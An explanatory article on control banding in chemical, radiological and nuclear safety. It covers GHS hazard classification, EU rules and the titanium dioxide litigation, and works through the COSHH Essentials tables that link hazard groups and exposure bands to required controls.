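# Control banding and the separation of hazard classes from required controls in chemical, radiological and nuclear safety

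## Why hazard and required controls are graded separately

Control banding is a method of choosing protective measures for work with hazardous chemicals without first measuring the air. The user puts the chemical in one of a few bands according to how harmful it is, puts the task in another band according to how much of the chemical is likely to reach a worker, and looks up the standard controls for that pair of bands. Pharmaceutical companies devised the method for new compounds with little or no toxicity data, according to *Control Banding*, an online guide from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety. Other industries lack data too. Thousands of chemicals have no occupational exposure limit (a ceiling on the concentration of a substance in workplace air), and Employment and Social Development Canada's *Control banding guideline* describes setting such a limit as slow and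 expensive.

Regulators of radioactive sources and nuclear material use a similar two-axis scheme. They grade how dangerous a source or material is on one scale and how strictly its holder must control it on another, then link the two scales with a written rule.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Suppose a garage uses a degreasing solvent whose vapour causes dizziness and, over years, damages the liver. It keeps two hundred litres in a sealed steel drum and another two hundred in an open bath, where a mechanic leans over to dip engine parts. Hazard is the solvent's capacity to cause harm whatever controls surround it, so it is the same in both places. Exposure, the contact between the person and the substance, is close to nil beside the drum and heavy over the bath. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given the exposure and the controls in place, so it is far higher at the bath. A lid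 or an extraction hood lowers the risk, but only using a different solvent, or none, changes the hazard.

The United Nations bases its Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) on the distinction between hazard and risk. In the GHS, hazard depends on a chemical's intrinsic capacity to interfere with normal biological processes, or to burn, explode or corrode. Risk also depends on exposure, a relation the GHS text summarizes as hazard × exposure = risk. The formula shows that reducing either factor reduces the risk, and that there is no risk without exposure. It is not a literal multiplication, because nobody measures hazard in units that would allow one.

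Microbiologists reason the same way. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The manual also distinguishes initial risk, which is the risk of a procedure with no control measures in place, from residual risk, which is the risk that remains after staff have applied them.

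Regulators grade a hazard as if nothing protected it because grading it by its current risk would be circular. A powerful radioactive source behind thick walls, locks and alarms has a low residual risk. A regulator who set the required protection on that basis would class the source as minor and let the owner remove the locks, which would make it dangerous again.

### The parts of a two-axis scheme

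The hazard scale ranks things by how much harm they can do, and the control scale ranks sets of protective measures from light to strict. A joining rule, often a small table, converts a hazard grade and a set of circumstances into a control grade. In a factory, the circumstances are how much of the substance gets into the air. For a radioactive source, they are who might want to steal it and how easily they could reach it, which security specialists call threat and vulnerability.

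The control scale can be short because, as CCOHS points out, employers have only a limited number of common approaches to controlling the vast number of chemicals that workers may encounter.

Employment and Social Development Canada prints a compact example of the whole arrangement. Its hazard bands run from A, for mild irritants, to D, for substances that can kill or cause serious disease, and each step corresponds to roughly a tenfold drop in the exposure limit one would expect. For dusts, band B covers limits of 0.1 to 1 milligram per cubic metre of air and band C covers 0.01 to 0.1. The second input is the amount of the chemical in the workplace at any one time. The controls are general ventilation (1), local exhaust, which draws off vapour or dust where it arises (2), enclosure (3) and specialist advice (4). A fifth band, E, holds carcinogens and sensitisers (substances that can cause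 an allergy), and its members go straight to specialist advice in any quantity. For the other bands the joining rule comes down to this table, in which a dash marks a combination with no entry:

| Amount in the workplace | Band A | Band B | Band C | Band D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grams or millilitres | – | – | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Kilograms or litres | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hundreds of kilograms or litres, up to a few tonnes | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
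| Many tonnes | 1 or 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

A garage with two litres of a band B solvent needs general ventilation, while one with two hundred litres needs local exhaust, even though the solvent is in band B in both cases.

A hazard scale can also exist without controls attached to it. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has proposed a method for sorting chemicals into five occupational exposure bands from health data alone. According to CCOHS, the method's output includes no recommendations on safe handling, and safety professionals must draw their own conclusions about controls. A rule linking hazard bands to controls has to be developed separately, and it has its own assumptions and possible errors.

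### One label for danger and precautions

The alternative to separate grading is a single label for both the danger and the precautions. Laboratory biosafety gradually came close to this, although it formally had two scales. Risk groups 1 to 4 grade infectious agents, and biosafety levels 1 to 4 grade laboratories by their design, equipment and working practices. Alfaisal University's *Classification of infective microorganisms by risk group* reproduces the WHO definition of group 4, which covers pathogens that usually cause serious disease, pass readily between individuals and usually have no effective treatment. The American handbook *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* took its early format from a division of both agents and laboratory activities into four classes or levels.

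Risk groups and biosafety levels are both numbered 1 to 4, so people assume that a group 3 agent requires a level 3 laboratory. WHO calls this a misconception and blames earlier editions of its own guidance for encouraging it. The risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people carrying it out. Growing a virus in bulk is more dangerous than testing one small sample of it, and some local rules take this into account. Florida State University, for example, raises the biosafety level for rabies virus or poliovirus by one step if the work could create aerosols, uses infected animals or involves large quantities. Yet St. Olaf College's safety page *Risk Groups* attaches precautions directly to the groups, even though it includes a warning that groups and levels do not equate.

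In 2020 WHO went further than keeping the scales apart and dropped the numbered levels. It replaced them with core requirements for every laboratory, "heightened control measures" where a risk assessment calls for them, and "maximum containment measures" for the most dangerous work. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from the American biosafety association ABSA, matches the heightened measures to the old levels 2 and 3 and the maximum measures to level 4. In the United States, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, takes a related view. Its core principle is a risk assessment of the particular protocol, since no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. This approach is reasonable for a laboratory with a trained biosafety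 officer, but it would not help a small garage, which has nobody to do the assessment and values control banding only for its lookup table. Other fields have also imitated biosafety levels, as the developer Anthropic did with its AI safety levels.

### What separation gains and what it costs

One practical reason to grade hazard and controls separately is that controls can improve without anyone having to relabel the hazard. The United Nations left exposure limits and other risk management decisions out of the GHS because it considered national authorities best placed to make them. A country can therefore halve its exposure limit for a solvent, or require better hoods, and the hazard classification on existing drums remains correct.

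One hazard can also need different controls in different uses. Transport rules have concentrated on acute poisoning and physical dangers such as fire, because exposures during transport are expected to be short. A factory worker may breathe the same substance for decades, so workplace rules must also cover chronic disease. A worker who makes a drug may need a hazard label and training, while a patient who takes it receives a leaflet about risks that a drug regulator has already judged acceptable at the prescribed dose.

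Grading hazard and controls separately also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Two inspectors who want different ventilation for the same workshop may disagree about whether the solvent causes cancer or about how much of it gets into the air. Toxicological studies bear on the first question and air samples on the second, and with separate scales the inspectors can see which they need. This depends on a common hazard scale, which the GHS protects by limiting what countries can change. An adopting country may leave out a whole hazard class or the milder categories within it. If it adopts a category, it should not change the cut-off values, and it must also adopt all the more severe categories in that class.

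These arguments are based on how the system is designed, and measurement is needed to show whether workers breathe less vapour as a result. CCOHS warns that control banding is not yet fully validated and that employers should keep monitoring any controls it recommends.

Grading hazards and controls separately has benefits, but it requires more judgements. A user must grade the hazard, grade the circumstances and apply the rule, and can make a mistake at each step. Employers without specialist knowledge, for whom control banding is intended, are also the most likely to misapply it. Employment and Social Development Canada expects different workplaces to arrive at different bands for the same chemical in the same industrial process, which makes the law harder to enforce. When the hazard is unknown, some employers assume the worst and aim for almost no exposure, while others assume a moderate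 hazard and use less stringent controls. The department observes that the general strictness of local safety law influences this choice.

The rule that combines hazard and exposure to select a control can be wrong even when both inputs are right. The Canadian table lists a few grams of a band D substance under both local exhaust and enclosure, and doesn't list several hundred kilograms of it at all. A less obvious fault is that the table uses the amount on the premises as a stand-in for exposure, so it assigns local exhaust to two hundred litres of a band B substance whether the substance is in a sealed drum or an open bath. The guideline advises users to consider physical state and manner of use as well, but the table has no place to enter them. CCOHS also notes that a foul-smelling product of low toxicity may need local exhaust for the comfort of the staff, although its band calls only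 for general ventilation.

The scales can also be mixed before any rule combines them. CCOHS's list of the factors that decide a product's "hazard band" includes the duration of the task, the quantity used and the type of work process, all of which describe exposure. A company that shortened the task would then lower the "hazard" of an unchanged chemical, and the separate scales would lose much of their benefit.

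### The graded approach

Two-axis schemes are one way to apply the graded approach, a broader principle under which the strictness of control should match what is at stake. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety and security, defined the term in its 2022 glossary. According to the definition, as quoted by VTT, a Finnish research centre, the stringency of control should be commensurate, "to the extent practicable", with the likelihood, possible consequences and level of risk of a loss of control. The person doing the grading therefore has to imagine a failure of control, such as an open lock or missing shielding, and consider how likely it is and how bad it would be.

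The principle covers the regulator's own effort as well as the owner's precautions. In its 2016 general safety requirements, the IAEA expects a regulatory body to organise itself and carry out its functions in proportion to the radiation risks of the facilities and activities it oversees. A hospital with one powerful radiotherapy source should therefore get more of an inspector's time than a factory with one weak gauge.

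The graded approach does not require two scales. A regulator could apply it with a single list of increasingly strict licence types, or by judging each case individually, as WHO now recommends. Using two scales adds a written rule that outsiders can check and criticise.

### Three regimes

**Chemicals.** A United Nations committee of experts maintains the GHS, which sorts chemicals into hazard classes such as carcinogenicity or flammability. *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, stresses that the system is neither a regulation nor a standard. It binds manufacturers only where a government has written it into national law, and the guide cites a UN report that found it not yet operational in more than 120 countries. Controls come from other sources. The best known for small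 and medium-sized firms is COSHH Essentials, a control banding tool from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator. Both the GHS and COSHH Essentials address accidents and everyday exposure, not theft.

Radioactive sources are sealed capsules of radioactive material that hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to check welds by radiography. The IAEA issues international guidance to states, whose regulators set binding rules for the hospitals and companies. The first concern was accidents. IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000) reviewed past cases and found that industrial radiography sources had caused the most accidents through loss of control. Operator error or neglect of procedures was behind 75% of them, and equipment was behind the rest. Its categories took account of the probability of accidents as well as the potential for injury,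 so this early hazard scale also partly measured risk. Theft has since become a separate concern. IAEA's *Security of Radioactive Material in Use and Storage and of Associated Facilities* (2019) covers security, which the IAEA grades on a separate scale.

Theft is the main concern with plutonium and enriched uranium because they can fuel a nuclear explosive. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is binding on states that join it. According to IAEA's *Security of Radioactive Material in Transport*, the convention and its amendment cover material in peaceful use, including during international transport, and, with certain exceptions, extend to domestic use, storage and transport. The IAEA supplements the treaty with detailed recommendations. Some nuclear material falls under two sets of these, because a thief might use it in a bomb or scatter it to expose people to radiation.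 IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Radioactive Material and Associated Facilities* advises operators of facilities that hold such material to consult both sets and apply the stricter measures.

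## How chemicals are classified by hazard alone

To classify a chemical under the GHS, a company or regulator collects and reviews the existing data on its hazards, then compares the data with published criteria. It assigns the chemical to one or more hazard classes, and usually to a category within each class that grades the severity of the hazard, with Category 1 the most severe. The tenth revised edition of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) has chapters on 17 physical hazards, 10 health hazards and 2 environmental hazards. The physical hazards include explosives, gases under pressure and solids that ignite in air. The health hazards include skin burns, acute poisoning, allergy, cancer and harm to reproduction. The environmental hazards are damage to aquatic life and to the ozone layer.

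The UN revises the system every two years. CIRS Group, a chemicals consultancy, reports that the eleventh edition came out on 12 September 2025 and that the twelfth was still in draft in July 2026. The eleventh edition expands the ozone chapter to cover substances "hazardous to the atmospheric system", according to United Nations training slides (2025). The amendments also deal with global warming and simple asphyxiants, which are gases that suffocate people by displacing oxygen.

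### From test result to label

Acute toxicity is the easiest class to follow because its categories depend on a number. Toxicologists estimate the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For swallowed substances, the dose determines the category, and the category determines the wording on the label:

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Signal word | Hazard statement |
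|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed (H300) |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed (H300) |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed (H301) |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed (H302) |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed (H303) |

A powder with an oral LD50 of 200 mg/kg in rats belongs in Category 3, so its label carries the signal word "Danger" and the hazard statement "Toxic if swallowed". A powder with an LD50 of 310 mg/kg is only somewhat less poisonous, but its label says "Warning" and "Harmful if swallowed". The committee took the cut-offs for Category 1 mainly from transport rules, and it added Category 5 for substances that might endanger only vulnerable people. Because countries may leave out the milder categories, a powder with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg carries a warning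 about swallowing in some countries and none in others.

Cancer has no equivalent of the LD50, so carcinogens are classified by the strength of the evidence. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones and 2 for suspected ones. Classifiers weigh all the evidence together. Good human data generally take precedence, but an absence of human cases does not necessarily outweigh a well-run animal study, and one strong positive study may be enough to classify a chemical. If a chemical causes tumours in animals by a mechanism that clearly does not operate in people, classifiers should leave it unclassified.

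The classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics, medicines and toys, shows how much room this leaves for judgement. The main evidence was a 1995 study by Heinrich and colleagues, in which rats that inhaled the dust developed lung tumours. The French health agency ANSES proposed Category 1B in May 2016, according to the General Court of the European Union in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). The Committee for Risk Assessment, the scientific panel of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), chose Category 2 by consensus in September 2017. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the committee's view. Its entry covered powder in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less, small enough to inhale. The label was to carry "Warning" and statement H351, "Suspected of causing cancer", and name inhalation as the route.

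The GHS itself requires no testing, so a chemical may lack a particular hazard statement either because it does not pose that hazard or because nobody has tested for it.

### What the category leaves out

The powder with an LD50 of 200 stays in Category 3 whatever the quantity, use, exposure or controls. Under the GHS, authorities may consider the likelihood of harm only after classification, when they decide what warnings or other measures a particular product needs.

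The category numbers also mean different things in different classes. For acute poisons they grade potency, while for carcinogens they grade the strength of the evidence. A weak carcinogen with decades of human data can therefore be placed in Category 1A, above a potent one that toxicologists have barely studied. Anyone assigning controls by category must first convert the categories to a common scale, as COSHH Essentials does with its hazard groups A to E.

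Even the GHS does not always classify chemicals by hazard alone. Classifiers sometimes have to consider pressure, temperature or physical state, and packaging can change whether a substance counts as explosive. A substance need not be classified if conclusive tests show that the body cannot absorb it. One annex describes how consumer products can be labelled according to the likelihood of injury, which is a measure of risk.

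### When a classification triggers a ban

The EU put the GHS into law through its Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation. The regulation itself bans nothing, but other EU laws attach duties and prohibitions to its hazard classes. The most important of these laws is REACH, the EU's main law on the registration and restriction of chemicals.

According to the European Commission, the ordinary REACH procedure requires a member state or ECHA to first find a risk that existing measures do not adequately control and that calls for action across the EU. A public consultation follows, and two committees assess the risk and the socio-economic effects. Article 68(2) of REACH provides a shorter route for substances classified in Category 1A or 1B for causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. The Commission can restrict the sale of these substances to consumers without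 a separate finding of risk. The ban isn't automatic, because the Commission still has to amend the list of restrictions. APA Engineering, a compliance company, describes a recent draft amendment that would update the list to match classifications made in 2024 and 2025. The laws on cosmetics, toys and pesticides contain similar default bans.

EU officials call this the generic approach to risk management, because legislators make one general assumption about exposure instead of estimating it for each use. Compared with a two-axis scheme, this reduces the exposure axis to a single question, such as whether consumers can buy the product. The answer is nearly always known in advance, so in practice the hazard category determines the control.

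Supporters of the approach argue mainly that it is faster. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, describes case-by-case assessment as slow and complex in *Explained* (2025), and argues that people remain exposed while it goes on. Its *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) argues that strong protection against the most harmful substances must put hazard at the centre. This argument is precautionary, because an exposure estimate can miss an unreported use or a child chewing a product not meant to be chewed, whereas a ban on sale does not depend on the estimate being right. A ban can also be simpler to enforce, since an inspector only has to show that the substance is present above a set concentration.

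Cefic's *Action 4 Avoid overly simplistic assessment use targeted restrictions instead* (2025), from the European chemical industry's trade association, disputes that last point. It cites a proposal to restrict skin sensitisers in textiles, which ECHA's enforcement forum warned "could be challenging" to enforce. The proposal covered many substances, and inspectors would have had trouble with sampling and analysis. Laboratories have to test for each substance in a hazard class, even if a ban on the whole class is quick to write.

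Industry mainly objects that such bans remove safe uses along with dangerous ones. BDI (2022), the federation of German industries, wants hazardous chemicals to remain available wherever they pose no unacceptable risk, and calls a general switch to the generic approach disproportionate. The objection is stronger for industrial uses than for consumer uses. A factory can enclose a process, train its staff and measure the air, so a ban based on hazard alone may prohibit work that is already well controlled. A general assumption about exposure is easier to defend for households, which have none of these controls. EU law partly reflects this difference by aiming the short route at consumer uses.

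A further problem is that when a category can close a market, companies have a reason to contest the science behind it, and governments that want a ban have a reason to press for a higher category. The choice of category mattered for titanium dioxide. France proposed Category 1B, which would have made the powder a candidate for a consumer restriction under Article 68(2), whereas Category 2, one step lower, did not.

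### Titanium dioxide in court

Pigment and paint manufacturers asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul even the milder classification. Cefic, paint-industry associations from Europe and America, and a German demolition and recycling company supported the manufacturers. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, ECHA, the European Parliament and the Council backed the Commission.

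The General Court annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide on 23 November 2022. Bergeson & Campbell, an American law firm that welcomed the decision, wrote in *European General Court Annuls Harmonized Classification and Labeling of Titanium Dioxide* (2022) that it knew of no earlier case in which a court had overturned an EU-wide classification.

Much of the case concerned whether the rats had inhaled too much dust for the study to be informative. Lungs continuously clear out particles, but a heavy enough load overwhelms the process, and tumours that follow may be due more to the overload than to the substance itself. To judge the load, the Committee for Risk Assessment had to calculate the dust's volume by dividing its mass by its density. It used the density of single particles, but titanium dioxide particles tend to clump, and the clumps are less dense, so the same mass fills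 more of the lung. The General Court concluded that the committee had left out relevant factors and that its finding of an acceptable load was implausible.

Another of the court's reasons bears directly on the separation of hazard from exposure. EU law allows a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the intrinsic property of causing cancer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the judges took "intrinsic" literally, to mean "properties which a substance has in and of itself". Titanium dioxide was dangerous only as breathable particles of a certain form, size and quantity, and only when they overloaded the lungs. The Committee for Risk Assessment had itself described the effect as not intrinsic "in a classical sense", and the Commission had attached a note to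 the entry explaining that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to impair the lungs' ability to clear it.

France and the Commission appealed. Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general advising the higher court, recommended in February 2025 that it overturn the annulment. In her reading, intrinsic properties can include hazards that come from a substance's form or physical state as well as its chemical composition. Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide* contrasts this broader reading with the final ruling.

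The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, so the annulment stands, but its reasoning was narrower than the lower court's. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court had exceeded its role by deciding whether the density value was appropriate, which was a question for scientists. The annulment was still justified because the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. That was enough to settle the case, so the judges did not examine the arguments about "intrinsic". Neither court ruled on whether titanium dioxide causes cancer in people. Bergeson & Campbell note that rats are unusually sensitive to lung overload and that scientists disagree on what the effect means for humans.

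Lawyers still disagree about how to read the definition after this ruling. Mayer Brown (2025), which represented some of the companies, maintains that the General Court's literal reading still stands. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, notes that the Court of Justice did not address the dispute. No court has overruled the literal reading, but the Court of Justice has not endorsed it either.

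The General Court's argument about quantity is weak. A hazard can be intrinsic even if it depends on quantity, because every poison needs a sufficient dose, and the LD50 is itself a quantity. The court's description of the effect as particle toxicity is more convincing. If any poorly soluble dust of the same fineness would have the same effect on the lungs, the hazard belongs to fine dust in general, and titanium dioxide is only one example. A system that classifies substance by substance then has no obvious place to record the hazard, and protection has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on dust in workplace air.

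### Hazard classes the EU has added since 2023

While this case was under appeal, the European Commission added hazard classes that are not in the GHS, through a regulation that took effect on 20 April 2023. Endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, have separate classes for effects on people and on the environment. Other new classes cover persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances, which break down slowly, build up in living things and poison them, and persistent, mobile and toxic substances, which can spread through water. Substances that are very persistent and also very bioaccumulative or very mobile qualify without any finding of toxicity.

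Since 1 May 2025, companies have had to apply the new classes to newly marketed substances, and since 1 November 2026 to those already on the market. For mixtures, *Addition of New Hazard Classes to the CLP Regulation*, from the German federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), gives starting dates of 1 May 2026 for new products and 1 May 2028 for existing ones. Some older mixtures may therefore lack the new labels until then.

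These classes broaden the idea of a hazard. DGUV's *Regulatory provisions*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, points out that earlier health classes name an actual harm, such as cancer, whereas "endocrine disruptor" describes how a substance acts in the body. One chemical can therefore be classified as both an endocrine disruptor and a carcinogen. Persistence and mobility are properties of the substance, but they matter because they predict how much of it people and wildlife will eventually encounter. The EU has in effect made an estimate of future exposure part of hazard classification. There is a practical reason to do so, since workplace controls such as fume hoods can't contain a substance in a river, and a pollutant that lasts for decades will outlast most of the controls around it.

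Cefic opposes any extension of the short route in Article 68(2). Extending that route to the new classes would let the EU restrict a substance because it lasts and spreads in the environment, before anyone had shown that it was toxic.

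## How COSHH Essentials turns a hazard group into a control

In Britain, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations (COSHH) require employers to assess the risks of the chemicals they use and adequately control exposure. Employers must choose the controls themselves, and a label such as "Toxic if swallowed" does not specify what ventilation a workshop needs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) devised COSHH Essentials for small firms that struggled to meet these duties.

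*An Introduction to a UK Scheme to Help Small Firms Control Health* (Russell, Maidment and colleagues, 1998) reported that Britain had exposure limits for about 600 substances, while the European inventory of commercial chemicals listed more than 100,000. Checking workplace air against a limit often required expertise and equipment that small firms lacked, and a survey for HSE had found that limits played little direct part in how firms managed risk. HSE considered helping firms set their own limits, but doubted that they could turn these into suitable controls. It decided instead to tell firms which controls to use, based on facts they could find on the safety data sheet that suppliers provide with a hazardous chemical.

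Industry already had schemes of this kind, but the early ones chose controls by hazard alone. Zalk and Nelson's *History and Evolution of Control Banding* (2006) describes a chemical industry method that matched four levels of cancer hazard directly to four levels of control. HSE's working party, which included union and industry representatives, added a prediction of how much of the chemical would get into the air.

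### Hazard statements and target concentrations

HSE's *COSHH essentials*, a technical guide for specialists from January 2017, explains how the working party derived the method. The user starts with the hazard statements on the label or safety data sheet and looks up the hazard group. Groups A to D each have a target range for the concentration in air, in milligrams per cubic metre for dust and parts per million (ppm) for vapour:

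| Hazard group | Dust (mg/m³) | Vapour (ppm) | Examples of hazard statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 | Causes skin irritation; may cause drowsiness or dizziness |
| B | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 | Harmful if swallowed; harmful if inhaled |
| C | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 | Toxic if swallowed; may cause respiratory irritation |
| D | Below 0.01 | Below 0.5 | Fatal if inhaled; suspected of causing cancer |
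| E | None | None | May cause cancer; may cause asthma symptoms if inhaled |

A chemical whose hazard statements fall in several groups goes into the highest one. For example, a degreaser that causes dizziness (group A) and may damage organs through repeated exposure (group C) goes into group C. HSE considers exposure adequately controlled at any concentration within the group's range, whereas the British chemical industry's own scheme asked firms to keep exposure as low as reasonably practicable.

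Because the groups depend on the label, small differences in classification can have large effects. The powder with an oral LD50 of 200 mg/kg belongs in group C, while the one with an LD50 of 310 mg/kg belongs in group B, where the target is ten times higher. Titanium dioxide powder with no health hazards on its label would be in group A, where up to 10 milligrams per cubic metre is acceptable. The EU's annulled label, "Suspected of causing cancer", would put it in group D, where the target is below 0.01 milligrams per cubic metre. The "may cause cancer" label that France wanted would have put it in group E.

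The group can also be wrong because the label is wrong. Zalk and Nelson report a comparison by Ruden and Hansson of EU classifications for 992 substances with a database of acute oral toxicity. The official class was too low for 152 substances and too high for 79. Missing data are also a problem because, in the original guide, HSE's *COSHH Essentials* (1999), group A includes every substance without a statement in groups B to E. An untested chemical can therefore be treated as leniently as one known only to irritate the skin.

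The table's paired target ranges for dust and vapour do not offer equal protection. For a vapour with a molecular weight of 100, group B's upper limit of 50 ppm is about 200 milligrams per cubic metre, two hundred times the upper limit for a group B dust. The toxicologist Ivan Brooke, who explained the hazard groups in a 1998 companion paper, acknowledged that this pairing was pragmatic and gave dusts a wider margin of safety, according to Zalk and Nelson.

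A separate group, S, covers chemicals that harm the skin or eyes, or that pass through the skin into the body. A chemical can be in both group S and one of groups A to E. The user then adds measures to prevent contact, such as suitable gloves, to the controls for airborne exposure. Better ventilation cannot replace these measures because, according to HSE's *Frequently asked questions*, it has little effect on exposure through the skin.

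### Predicting the exposure

The user next estimates how readily the chemical becomes airborne. Solids that stay in pellets have low dustiness. Granular solids such as soap powder have medium dustiness, because their dust settles quickly. Fine powders such as cement have high dustiness, because their dust stays in the air for minutes. For liquids at room temperature, a boiling point below 50 °C means high volatility and one above 150 °C means low volatility.

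Liquids evaporate faster when heated, so the boiling-point cut-offs for volatility rise with the process temperature. At a process temperature of *T* °C, volatility is high for boiling points up to 2*T* + 10 °C, low for boiling points of at least 5*T* + 50 °C, and medium in between. At 50 °C, the cut-offs are 110 and 300 °C, so a liquid that boils at 134 °C has medium volatility. Its volatility becomes high once the process reaches 62 °C.

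The amount used in each task or batch is small (grams or millilitres), medium (kilograms or litres) or large (tonnes or cubic metres). Combining it with dustiness or volatility gives an exposure predictor band from EP1, the lowest, to EP4:

| Amount per task | Low dustiness or volatility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, grams | EP1 | EP1 | EP2 |
| Solid, kilograms | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
| Solid, tonnes | EP2 | EP4 | EP4 |
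| Liquid, millilitres | EP1 | EP2 | EP2 |
| Liquid, litres | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
| Liquid, cubic metres | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |

The working party filled in this table by professional judgement. The amount bands are so wide that one litre and several hundred litres fall in the same band. The 1999 guide advises users who are in doubt to choose the larger amount and the dustier description.

Each band has a predicted concentration for each of three control approaches. Control approach 1 is good general ventilation. Control approach 2 is engineering control, usually local exhaust ventilation. Control approach 3 is containment, an enclosure that may leak slightly. HSE assumes that engineering control cuts exposure to a tenth of the level under general ventilation, and that containment cuts it to a hundredth. It describes these figures as cautious in many cases. They produce the following predictions,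 in milligrams per cubic metre for solids and ppm for liquids:

| Form and control approach | EP1 | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, general ventilation (1) | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | Above 10 |
| Solid, engineering control (2) | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Solid, containment (3) | Below 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Liquid, general ventilation (1) | Below 5 | 5 to 50 | 50 to 500 | Above 500 |
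| Liquid, engineering control (2) | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 5 | 5 to 50 | 5 to 500 |
| Liquid, containment (3) | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 |

The predictions for EP4 liquids do not follow the tenfold steps. If exposure under general ventilation is above 500 ppm, a tenfold cut leaves more than 50 ppm and a hundredfold cut leaves more than 5 ppm, but HSE's ranges extend below those figures. The working party checked its predictions against published measurements where it could find them and otherwise relied on peer review. Later researchers tested the predictions in the field.

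### Two liquids of medium volatility

The user chooses the least strict control approach predicted to keep concentrations within or below the target range. If even containment would not bring them low enough, the user needs control approach 4, which means expert advice.

Suppose a workshop uses, at room temperature, five litres of a liquid that boils at 110 °C. The liquid has medium volatility and the amount is in litres, so the task is in band EP3. If the liquid is classified as "Harmful if inhaled", it is in group B and the target is 5 to 50 ppm. General ventilation would leave 50 to 500 ppm, which is above the target. Engineering control would leave 5 to 50 ppm, which meets it, so the workshop needs control approach 2.

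If the liquid is instead "Fatal if inhaled", it falls in group D, with a target below 0.5 ppm. The predicted exposures don't change, because they depend only on the boiling point and the amount. Engineering control leaves exposure at least ten times too high, and containment still leaves 0.5 to 5 ppm. Cutting 500 ppm to 0.5 ppm would take a thousandfold reduction, but HSE credits containment with only a hundredfold one. The workshop therefore needs control approach 4.

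If the workshop uses only a few millilitres, the task falls to band EP2 and both liquids need less strict controls. The group B liquid needs only general ventilation, with a predicted exposure of 5 to 50 ppm, while the group D liquid needs containment, with a predicted exposure of 0.05 to 0.5 ppm. Using cubic metres instead of litres doesn't change the control for either liquid, because a medium-volatility liquid is in EP3 at both scales.

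A workshop that cannot use less could switch to a less volatile liquid. A group D liquid that boils above 150 °C has low volatility, so litres of it fall in EP2 and need containment instead of expert advice. The 1999 guide suggests looking for less volatile substitutes, but warns that a higher boiling point does not generally justify choosing one in a higher hazard group.

The Canadian table assigns general ventilation to any two litres of a band B liquid on the premises, while COSHH Essentials requires local exhaust for two litres used in a task, unless the liquid has low volatility. The two schemes have the same target ranges for dusts in bands B and C, so schemes that classify hazards in the same way can still require different controls because they estimate exposure differently.

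Applied to every combination, HSE's rule gives these control approaches:

| Hazard group | EP1 | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 for solids, 2 for liquids |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 for solids, 3 for liquids |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### Where the published chart is stricter

Users of the 1999 guide did not see the exposure predictor bands. They looked up the hazard group, amount and dustiness or volatility in a single chart, which is stricter than the derived table for some liquids. HSE's technical guide lists three differences. The chart has a fourth, which is the last row here:

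| Liquid and amount | Derived approach | Approach in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high volatility, litres | 1 | 2 |
| Group B, high volatility, cubic metres | 2 | 3 |
| Group C, medium volatility, cubic metres | 3 | 4 |
| Group C, high volatility, cubic metres | 3 | 4 |

HSE changed the group A entry after tests showed that general ventilation was not enough. It describes the group B change and the group C change for medium volatility as precautionary. That fits Russell and colleagues' principle that the whole scheme should lean towards caution, but not so far that employers would ignore its advice as needlessly expensive.

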